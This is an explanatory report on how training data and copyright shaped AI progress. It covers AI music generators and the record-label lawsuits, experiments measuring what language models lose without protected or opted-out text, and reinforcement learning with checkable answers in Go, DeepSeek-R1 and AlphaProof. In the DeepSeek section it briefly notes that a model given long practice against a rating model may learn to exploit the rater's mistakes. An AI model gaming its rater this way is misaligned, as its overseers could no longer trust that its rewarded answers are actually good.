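OpenAI demonstrated AI music shortly before GPT-3, but the public waited more than three and a half years for a convenient music generator. The wait in the other four media was between nine months and about a year and a half. Lawsuits can't directly explain the difference, because the first major lawsuit in every medium came after the public release. Fear of a lawsuit could still have kept developers away from music between 2020 and 2023.

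### Jukebox and the length of a song

OpenAI built and released the first system, Jukebox, despite the risk of a copyright lawsuit. Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues (2020) scraped 1.2 million songs and paired them with lyrics, artists' names and genres from LyricWiki. Their model could sing new words in a voice close to Frank Sinatra's or Céline Dion's. OpenAI published the trained model and its code for public download, and the record companies did not sue at the time. On a strict definition of release, Jukebox was released on the same date it was demonstrated.

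Few people had much use for Jukebox because it took about nine hours to generate one minute of music. Its samples were often noisy and never repeated a chorus.

Much of the difficulty came from the length of the data. A CD-quality recording stores 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a four-minute song contains about 10 million numbers, while a large colour image contains about 3 million. Dhariwal and colleagues compressed the sound into codes, with one code at the coarsest level for every 128 measurements. A transformer then predicted these codes one at a time, as a language model predicts tokens, and two more models filled in the detail. A four-minute song still had about 83,000 coarse codes. The transformer could process only 8,192 at once, or about 24 seconds of music, so the first chorus was no longer in its input when it generated the second.

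Google's *MusicLM* (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023) used a much shorter representation. The model first predicts tokens that capture the melody and rhythm, at 25 a second, and then predicts other tokens that supply the exact sound. A four-minute song therefore needs 6,000 tokens for its outline, about a fourteenth of Jukebox's number. MusicLM's pieces were coherent for several minutes, although the paper left modelling verses and choruses to future work.

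This is good evidence that AI music needed better methods, but the quantity of numbers in a song can't be the whole problem. Even a silent four-second video of 768 by 448 pixels contains about 100 million numbers, ten times as many as a song, and people could generate clips of roughly that size before Suno opened its website. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, which makes them easy to compress and predict. A song is harder in another respect, because a chorus has to match one the listener heard a minute earlier.

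### Music without captions

Another obstacle, according to Agostinelli and colleagues, was that few recordings come with a description of how they sound. A model that takes written requests has to learn which words go with which results. People often caption photographs on websites, but hardly anyone publishes a recording with a description like "a calming violin melody backed by a distorted guitar riff".

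Captioned datasets were far larger for images than for music. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to online images with their captions. LAION found the images in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used the text that site owners attach to images for blind visitors and search engines as captions. It then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each caption matched its image, and discarded the poor matches. Stability AI and its partners trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B. For music, Google had ten professional musicians describe about 5,500 ten-second clips, which was enough to test a model but far too little to train one.

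Google solved this by training MusicLM without captions. An earlier model, MuLan, had learned to turn both music and text into lists of 128 numbers, so that a recording and a suitable description got similar lists. MuLan could learn this even from text only loosely related to the music. During training, MusicLM received MuLan's list for each recording. When somebody typed a request, it received the list for the text instead. Google could therefore train MusicLM on 280,000 hours of uncaptioned music, whose source it did not name.

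In a listening test, people heard two clips and judged which better fitted a written description. Each source appeared in 600 comparisons. Real recordings won 472, MusicLM won 312, and Riffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that two hobbyists had adapted to draw pictures of sound waves, won 158. MusicLM was clearly better than its rivals but still well short of real music, so legal concerns were not the only obstacle to a finished Google product in January 2023.

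### MusicLM and the licensed models

Google held MusicLM back for a while. Agostinelli and colleagues wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". They worried about the "potential misappropriation of creative content" and about a model that might serve some musical cultures badly or exploit them. They also tested whether MusicLM copied its training data, by giving it up to ten seconds of a training recording and comparing the five seconds it generated next with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately.

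These reasons are closely related to copyright but not identical to it. In May 2023, Google let people sign up for a restricted version that would not produce singing or imitate named artists. Its caution therefore delayed public access to instrumental music by about four months, and to music with vocals by longer.

Developers who wanted to avoid the legal risk could license music instead. Meta released MusicGen in June 2023, and *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023) reports that it was trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music. Most of it came from Shutterstock and Pond5, which sell background music for films and advertisements. Listeners rated the largest version of MusicGen slightly above MusicLM for overall quality, even though MusicLM was trained on 14 times as much music. The need for permission was evidently not a major obstacle to building a good instrumental model.

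If copyright delayed any musical capability, it was probably singing. All 390,000 of the licensed tracks from Shutterstock and Pond5 were instrumental, and so were the 1,800 hours of licensed music used to train *Music ControlNet* (2023), a system that lets composers specify a melody and rhythm. MusicGen could not generate convincing vocals. A developer who wanted a model to generate sung pop music needed recordings of pop songs, and the three large record companies owned most of the popular ones.

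### Two start-ups and their data

Suno, a start-up in Massachusetts, opened its website in December 2023. Users could type a short description and get a complete song, with lyrics and singing, within about a minute. Udio, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in April 2024.

Neither company had licences from the large record companies. In a court filing in October 2026, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with a free downloading tool, according to *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) by PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright cases. Suno denies that this was unlawful and argues that it was fair use. Antonio Rodriguez, one of its investors, told *Rolling Stone* in 2024 that he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with record company deals, because he thought it needed to build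 the product without those constraints. His statement is unusually direct evidence that licensing would have slowed Suno down, but it is an investor's guess and doesn't show by how much.

It is harder to say why start-ups reached this point before OpenAI and Google. One explanation is that music is a fairly small business. Recorded music earns about $30 billion a year worldwide, far less than companies spend on programmers' salaries, and OpenAI had an obvious reason to put its money into language models after 2020. But the effect of a small market is difficult to separate from that of high legal risk, because companies weigh potential revenue against that risk. A dispute with the record companies, which also supply much of the music on YouTube, could have hurt Google far more than Suno, which had no other business.

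Generating songs with AI has since become routine. The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of listening on Deezer, and up to 85% of that listening was fraudulent in 2025, typically fake plays meant to collect royalties. The number of uploads therefore reflects how cheap AI songs are to make, but is a poor measure of how much people want them.

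In November 2025 the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one real song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% could not tell which were which. If success meant labelling all three songs correctly, coin tosses would have succeeded one time in eight, so a 3% success rate suggests that the choice of songs misled people or that many answered "don't know". Even so, listeners plainly couldn't identify the AI songs reliably, which puts the competence date no later than 2025. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that a year later, 74% of people who use streaming services believed they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data indicated that 57% had some.

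### What the lawsuits changed

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Suno released several better models while the case went on. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both start-ups the next month. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in autumn 2026. Sony had not settled with Udio by June 2026, and Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that the label has filed a second case in New York over thousands more recordings.

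The settlements have changed what Udio and Suno offer their users. Udio stopped letting users download their songs when it settled with Universal. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno has limited monthly downloads and, as it had agreed with Warner, retired all its earlier models on 9 September 2026. Its new v6 models became available the same day, so users could still generate songs.

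Suno trained v6 from scratch on music licensed from Warner and two smaller companies, BMG and Believe, and on users' choices between pairs of songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026) quotes the company's product chief, Jack Brody, as saying the data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Brody also claims the new models are more capable than the old ones. If so, a developer can now make a leading music generator without the two largest catalogues.

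Universal and Sony dispute that v6 is free of their music, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train it on unlicensed recordings (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The users in the preference records were presumably choosing between songs made by earlier models, which had learned from recordings Suno did not license. Some of what v6 learned about pleasing listeners may therefore come indirectly from the disputed music.

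The 2024 case against Suno concerns 560 recordings, and PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that the new one concerns 60,202. US law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum for damages has risen from $84 million to about $9 billion. A court would probably award much less, partly because it may count a whole album as one work.

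No American court has yet decided whether training on recordings is fair use. In June 2026 Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) predicted a ruling that summer, but the judge in Suno's case has since given the parties until 22 June 2027 to file their main motions. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) explains that the case also involves a separate law against bypassing technical locks, which the record companies say Suno broke by getting around YouTube's download protection. Suno could win on fair use and still lose over how it got the recordings, much as Anthropic did with its pirated books.

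European courts have moved faster. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German royalty collector that had already won a case there against OpenAI over song lyrics. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) calls the decision a landmark. But it came more than two and a half years after Suno's launch, and Suno still released v6 globally six weeks later.

Record companies have meanwhile begun supplying music to AI companies. *Universal Music Group and ElevenLabs Announce Multi-Year Strategic Agreement* (Hinkle, 2026) describes a September 2026 deal in which Universal licensed music to ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a service that lets fans remix songs by artists who agree to take part. Musicians may not get a share of the new money, and the American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over what the two companies received in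 AI settlements.

University researchers seem worse off than the companies. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *PopMelodyGen* that the shortage of pop melodies researchers may legally share is a bottleneck. They wrote a program that composes artificial melodies by fixed rules, trained a model on those melodies, and fine-tuned it on a small collection of licensed pop. They were still working around copyright in November 2026, when anyone could generate a finished song on Suno's website.

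### How long permission takes

Comparing the release dates of unlicensed models and the first similar licensed ones gives a rough idea of how long a strict copyright rule might have delayed AI music. The first widely used licensed song generator was probably Eleven Music. ElevenLabs released it in August 2025, 20 months after Suno, having made deals with organisations that represent independent labels and songwriters.

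Images took less time. Adobe introduced its image generator Firefly in March 2023, seven months after Stable Diffusion, and opened it for commercial use that September. Adobe could move quickly because it already ran Adobe Stock, a library of hundreds of millions of pictures whose contributors had accepted terms that Adobe treated as permission to train on them. It also used openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some by Midjourney, a model trained on unlicensed images.

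Many programmers had given others permission to reuse their code long before anyone wanted to train AI on it. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, let others copy and change code if they keep the copyright notice. "Copyleft" licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. OpenAI collected code from 54 million public GitHub repositories for the model behind Copilot. The programmers who sued over Copilot in November 2022 objected mainly that it could reproduce their code without the notices their licences required.

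BigCode, an open research project, later built a collection limited to permissively licensed code and let programmers withdraw their work. Its StarCoder model, released in May 2023, matched or beat an early version of the model behind Copilot. StarCoder came out 23 months after Copilot's first preview, a longer gap than in music, even though the code was free and already had licences. BigCode had much less money than OpenAI, so part of its delay had nothing to do with permission. Copilot arrived early partly because programs can be tested automatically and partly because code was plentiful.

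These delays are only a loose guide to what would have happened under a stricter law. Adobe and ElevenLabs might have started later if others had not already proved that customers wanted such products. Record companies might also have refused to license anything to a start-up whose product did not yet exist. But developers with no alternative to licensing would have started negotiating sooner.

In video, a developer's access to footage depends on who hosts it as well as who owns it. YouTube uploaders keep their copyright but give the platform broad rights to use their videos, and Google, which owns YouTube, has confirmed that it trains AI on some of them. Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps, opened its Kling generator to users in June 2024, six months before OpenAI released Sora. Hosting the footage was an advantage but not a necessity, since Runway released Gen-2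 a year before Kling without having a video platform. In 2024 the news site 404 Media published a leaked Runway spreadsheet that listed thousands of YouTube channels as sources of training footage.

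## What does a model lose when protected text is left out?

Licensed music generators differed from their unlicensed rivals in budget and design as well as training data, so comparing them can't show how much worse a model gets without protected material. Researchers have measured this more directly in language models, by training nearly identical ones with and without protected text.

### Websites that block AI crawlers

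In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers, even if the page had been collected years before the owner objected. This removed 8% of the tokens. News, science and health sites, including the BBC, the *New York Times* and WebMD, lost the most pages.

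Fan and colleagues call the effect on performance the data compliance gap:

data compliance gap = score of the model trained on everything − score of the model trained without the blocked sites

The two models must differ only in whether their training data includes the blocked sites. The exact method is to train both from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. An approximation that takes less is to train one model without the blocked sites until training is nearly complete, copy it, and finish training each copy on different text. Only this last stage has to be repeated for each comparison.

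Using the exact method, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. On ten benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. The 0.3-point difference is almost certainly noise and comes from a single benchmark, WinoGrande, in which the model must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Without WinoGrande, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points.

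The team then removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6%. Scores did not fall even on questions about political claims and about facts that had changed over time, where newspapers should help most. But on narrower tests, leaving out the blocked sites made the model worse at recalling facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at resisting false statements written to deceive it.

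Leaving out blocked sites weakened a model's performance in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and finished training it on another 100 billion, either with or without pages from nine blocked medical publishers. Adding the medical pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science claims. Adding blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites did not consistently change scores on tests of those subjects.

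The medical result is plausible, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The 1.6-point difference amounts to eight questions on the usual 500-question PubMedQA test, and a shorter training run showed no gain on that test. The medical sites also held about 10 billion tokens, versus 1 billion for the news sites and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so medicine may have stood out partly because there was more of it to add back.

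Both models in the main comparison were trained on 100 billion tokens, so it tested the effect of losing particular pages, not of having less text. The scaling law suggests that having 8% less text matters very little. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, cutting 1 trillion tokens by 8% raises the data penalty from 0.085 to about 0.088, which lowers the probability of the correct token by roughly 0.3% on average.

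### The same facts on other sites

The losses seem to be so small mainly because much of the protected text also appears on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched both collections for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. Such documents made up 0.354% of the full collection and 0.267% of the filtered one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained after the newspaper's own site was removed. Many of the remaining matches were republished articles, for example on a personal blog that didn't block crawlers.

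Medical Xpress, one of the blocked health sites, itself republishes material from elsewhere, including a Stanford University announcement of a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome. A model can learn about the test from another site that carried the same text. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so other writers can lawfully report those facts in their own words.

If this explanation is right, a model should lose more where there are fewer substitutes for the missing text. A major election result is on thousands of sites, but a detail from a specialist medical review might be on only one or two. If more sites block crawlers, as they have been doing since 2023, the substitutes may disappear too. Removing the news publishers tested this, but it left in all the blogs, encyclopedias and forums that repeat the news.

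### Training only on openly licensed text

Respecting opt-outs is a mild restriction, because copyright also protects most of the remaining 92% of the text, whose owners hadn't blocked the crawlers. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter rule in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collecting 8 terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it for any purpose. The 30 sources include scientific papers, US patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, Wikipedia and computer code.

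They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use, and text written by language models trained on unlicensed text. They also left out several collections whose licence labels they didn't trust, since people sometimes repost copyrighted work under a licence they have no right to grant. After they filtered out duplicates, bad scans and most of the code, 1.8 terabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens.

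That was too little for the models they wanted to train, so they repeated it. They trained two versions of their 7-billion-parameter model, Comma. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens, with the best sources repeated six times, and the other on 2 trillion, with some sources repeated up to 16 times. The table compares Comma with models of the same size that other developers trained on equal amounts of unlicensed text. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA tests practical knowledge of physical objects. HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

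| Model | Tokens | Average of 11 tests | MMLU (exam questions) | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 |
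| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 |

Comma's averages look as good as its rivals' largely because of two programming tests. On the other nine tests, the smaller run averages 58.9 against LLaMA's 59.9, and the larger run 60.6 against Llama 2's 62.1. Openly licensed code is plentiful, so the strict licensing rule did little harm to Comma's programming scores. Comma also probably benefited from better training methods, since its rivals date from 2023 and 2024.

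Kandpal and colleagues ran a fairer test by training small models in the same way on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on Comma's text averaged 40.8 on seven tests without any programming, while the one trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, averaged 43.7. The Comma-trained model matched or slightly beat the FineWeb one on the two tests of academic knowledge, but scored far lower on HellaSwag, at 39.9 against 48.2. Performance on HellaSwag depends heavily on text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs, and the Common Pile has little of these. Scientists often publish under open licences because their funders require it, but few people put such a licence on their blog posts.

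The Common Pile also suggests that developers under a strict licensing rule would probably still have had enough text to build something like GPT-3. About half of the dataset dates from 2020 or later. If the same is true of the filtered text, a developer in 2020 could have had around 230 billion tokens, not far below the 300 billion that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Collecting the text would have taken time, and the resulting model would have known less about everyday life.

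### Newspapers and novels in Norwegian

Norwegian has only about five million speakers, so a fact is less likely to appear on several Norwegian websites. In November 2023, organisations representing Norway's publishers and authors demanded payment for the use of their works in AI training. The government asked the National Library to find out how much those works improved a model. According to *The Mímir Project* (National Library of Norway, 2024), the researchers had six months to do everything from collecting the text to writing the report.

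*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments more fully. The library had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in Norway. The team built a base collection of 40 billion words without the publishers' protected books and newspapers, and an extended collection of 82 billion words that included them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each collection, for the same number of steps. They also trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine selections of protected text. In all, they trained 17 models and tested them on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and answering questions.

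| Protected text added | Words | Average change from base model |
|---|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (extended collection) | 26.1 billion | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 billion | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain in Norwegian, whereas removing over a thousand news publishers from an English collection changed almost nothing. This is likely because Norwegian lacks substitutes for newspaper text. The choice of tests may also explain some of the difference, since some tests use the kind of text newspapers print, such as professional reviews.

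Other differences in training also contributed to these gains. The models trained on newspapers or nonfiction had 10,000 more training steps than the base model used for comparison. Training on the extended collection took the same number of steps as training on the base collection, but the extended collection also contained about 16 billion more words of other material, because the team added foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages.

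Training on fiction made the model's writing more varied but gave it the worst grammar and punctuation of any model in the comparison. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate known for his extremely long sentences. The National Library of Norway acknowledges that training repeated the small fiction collection more than five times but the newspapers only about twice. The team also lacked good tests of creative writing, so novels may help a model write stories even if they are useless for the tasks in the experiment.

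The benefit of protected text nearly vanished when the team started from Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mainly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral 7B's training data may already have been so large that more text of any kind made little difference, or it may have included similar protected material. The developer has not said what the data contained. The second possibility makes it hard to conclude that a Norwegian developer could do without protected text. Under its later agreement with Kopinor, the National Library may start from somebody else's model, and Norwegian newspapers seem to add least to models built that way.

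Some owners objected after they saw the results, and the team had to remove about 1 billion words of newspapers from the base collection before releasing any models. Models retrained without those few newspapers performed as well as before, even though the language is small. Losing nearly all the newspapers would probably make the models measurably worse.

### Names from pirated books

These experiments all involved training new models, which is too expensive at the scale of a commercial chatbot. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for the effect of protected text in models that companies had already released. They studied 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, the pirated collection that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded in 2021. For each book, they took up to 100 short passages, hid a name in each, and asked six models to supply it. In one passage from a children's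 novel, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the correct answer is "Grover".

Directly comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the pirates may have preferred popular books, which models also know from reviews and summaries. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes a book's chance of being in the collection but doesn't otherwise affect the result. A lottery would be ideal, but they used the year of publication, because Books3 covers some years much better than others. A book from 2018, for example, was much more likely to be included than one from 2022. If models are unusually good at supplying names from books published in the well-covered years, and the year has no other effect, then Books3 must be the cause.

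By this method, a book's inclusion in Books3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 2.8. Jia and Nagaraj describe these as gains of 21% and 23%, because the models got only about 11 or 12 names in 100 right to begin with. Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model gained between 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the smallest Llama model had no detectable gain. The effect was strongest for obscure books and negative for the most popular ones. Nobody has explained the negative effect, but models could clearly learn about famous novels without having the full text.

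Publication year is an imperfect substitute for random assignment, because people have had less time to discuss a book from 2022 online, and some models may have finished training before it came out. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for popularity, which deals with only part of this problem. Other pirate libraries may have covered the same years well, so some of the effect may come from pirated books in general.

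Another problem could make the effect look too small. Jia and Nagaraj needed the text of every book to write their questions, and they got it from Library Genesis. Any developer that used Library Genesis, as Anthropic did, could also have obtained the books outside Books3. If Claude learned from many of those too, both groups in the comparison included pirated books it had trained on.

Matthew Sag, the law professor who filed a brief in *In re OpenAI*, argues in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that the study doesn't measure performance in any sense people should care about. Other researchers had used the same test to detect memorisation, and Sag argues that a model's ability to supply a missing name is almost no evidence of whether it can translate, summarise or reason. He also worries that lawyers and politicians will repeat the 21% to 23% figure without the caveats.

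Sag is right that recalling two or three more names per hundred does not make a model a fifth better, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. But he goes too far when he treats recall as nearly worthless. Someone who asks a chatbot about a little-known book or a rare disease needs it to remember particular facts, and those facts are the least likely to be repeated elsewhere. The study is fairly good evidence that models lose rare knowledge when their training data omits its source, though it is weak evidence about general ability.

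### Larger models

Books3 improved a larger Llama model but not the smallest one, so experiments on small models may understate what is lost when protected text is left out. A model with few parameters can't store many rare facts, so removing them from its training data makes little difference. Fan and colleagues raise this problem, and one of their tests illustrates it. They wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions based on *New York Times* articles. Their model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the one trained without blocked sites got 27.5%, both barely better than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, got 91.7% right without being given the articles. It may have learned the answers from the newspaper, learned them elsewhere or worked some of them out, but we can't tell which by comparing small models like these.

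A Swiss group has applied the same opt-out rule to a much larger model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages. They checked the robots.txt files of the largest English and non-English sites in January 2025 and removed all pages from sites that had opted out, including pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. If they couldn't find a site's file, they kept its pages.

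The table compares the two Apertus models with Meta's Llama 3.1 models of the same sizes, which also learned from about 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | General language tests (average) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.3 | 75.9 |

Apertus keeps up on general language at both sizes. On MMLU, which requires more factual knowledge, it is 2 points behind at the smaller size and almost 11 behind at the larger one. One would expect this wider gap if large models make better use of the rare facts on blocked sites. But about 40% of Apertus's text was in languages other than English, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues say that their schedule left no time to work out the best training settings for each size. Those differences probably matter more than losing 8%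 of the English text. Isolating the effect of the blocked sites would require a second 70-billion-parameter model, trained identically but with those sites put back.

Apertus also depended partly on other companies' data. In the later stages of training, the team used a model based on Llama 3.1 to rate Apertus's answers on ordinary topics and Alibaba's Qwen3 to rate those on controversial ones. Meta and Alibaba have not published the training data for those models. Protected text can still influence a model through such ratings, even after developers remove that text from the pretraining data.

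The two rules would affect a company building the most advanced models very differently. A developer that respects opt-outs can still find 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus shows, and would mainly risk losing specialist and little-known facts. A developer limited to open licences would soon run short of text. It would have to repeat the filtered Common Pile almost 80 times to match the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3, and even 16 repetitions were probably too many for Comma. The shortage would do less harm to abilities that a model can improve by practising on problems with checkable answers, though none of these experiments tested this.

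## Why did mathematics and programming outrun robotics?

If a program can easily check whether an answer is right, a model can learn from its own attempts and needs far fewer human examples. This explanation is the strongest rival to those based on data. It predicts that AI should master games, mathematics and programming early and housework late, even if people had recorded all of them equally well.

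### Go without human games

The result of a board game is very easy to check because the rules determine who has won. Even so, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, started from human data. According to Scientific American, it analysed millions of moves by expert players and also played many games against itself.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explains how it learned. In each position, a neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win. The program then searched ahead with 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually found better moves than the network's first guess. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner, and the improved network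 made later searches stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used 4 of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for the older version.

That score exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. Two design changes were each worth about 600 Elo points. For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had the same design and algorithm but also used human data.

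Human games were therefore not needed to master Go, and imitating them may have limited how well AlphaGo played. But they may have helped DeepMind master the game sooner, since the version that learned from them came first.

### Practising on problems with known answers

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to a language model. They took a pretrained model and gave it questions without any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and software marked each one right or wrong. Training then made the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. The strength of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

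A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Here r is the reward for one attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts at the same question. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 3 or 5, and the model makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 33 + 19 = 52 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 33 + 19 − 6 = 46 | 1 | +1.73 |
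| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 33 + 19 + 6 = 58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The correct answer is 46, because six numbers are divisible by both 3 and 5 and should count only once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the second attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. The update makes each token of that attempt more probable and each token of the other three less probable, within a limit on how far one update can go. That attempt happened to subtract the numbers it had counted twice, without being told to, and after many similar questions the model will do so more often. However, the check would also reward an attempt that reached 46 by faulty reasoning.

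DeepSeek's model made about 5.3 million attempts in this way. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to write longer answers and go back over its steps, without any examples of how to do so.

The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, has the same pretrained base as the earlier DeepSeek-V3, so differences in pretraining data can't explain why it did better. It improved most on tasks where answers could be checked quickly.

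| Test | Checking during R1's training | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Compare with the known answer | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | Run tests | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | Run tests, but too slowly for much practice | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | No exact check | 24.9% | 30.1% |

Chat is a partial exception. R1's score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 70.0% to 87.6%, although no program can measure exactly how good such an answer is. DeepSeek used a second model to rate the answers, but only for the last 400 steps of training, because with more practice a model may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. DeepSeek also trained R1 on additional examples of writing and conversation, so practice doesn't account for the whole improvement.

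### Checking proofs

Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check proofs written in it. The user states a theorem and then enters commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. If the theorem is that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", for instance, one tactic can split the goal into proving Q and proving P. Lean accepts the proof only when nothing remains to be proved and every step follows from the rules of logic.

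Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They first pretrained a model on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. Training required many more problems than people had written in Lean, so another model translated about a million problems written in ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them, and Lean would check the result.

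At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days, during which it trained on variations of the problem.

AI has since moved from competitions to research. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026) reports that people had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and that the new proof covers every dimension. The proof also settles the Kakeya and Stein restriction conjectures. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a Lean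 version the next day. In early December the company posted a counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the central theorem, according to *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026).

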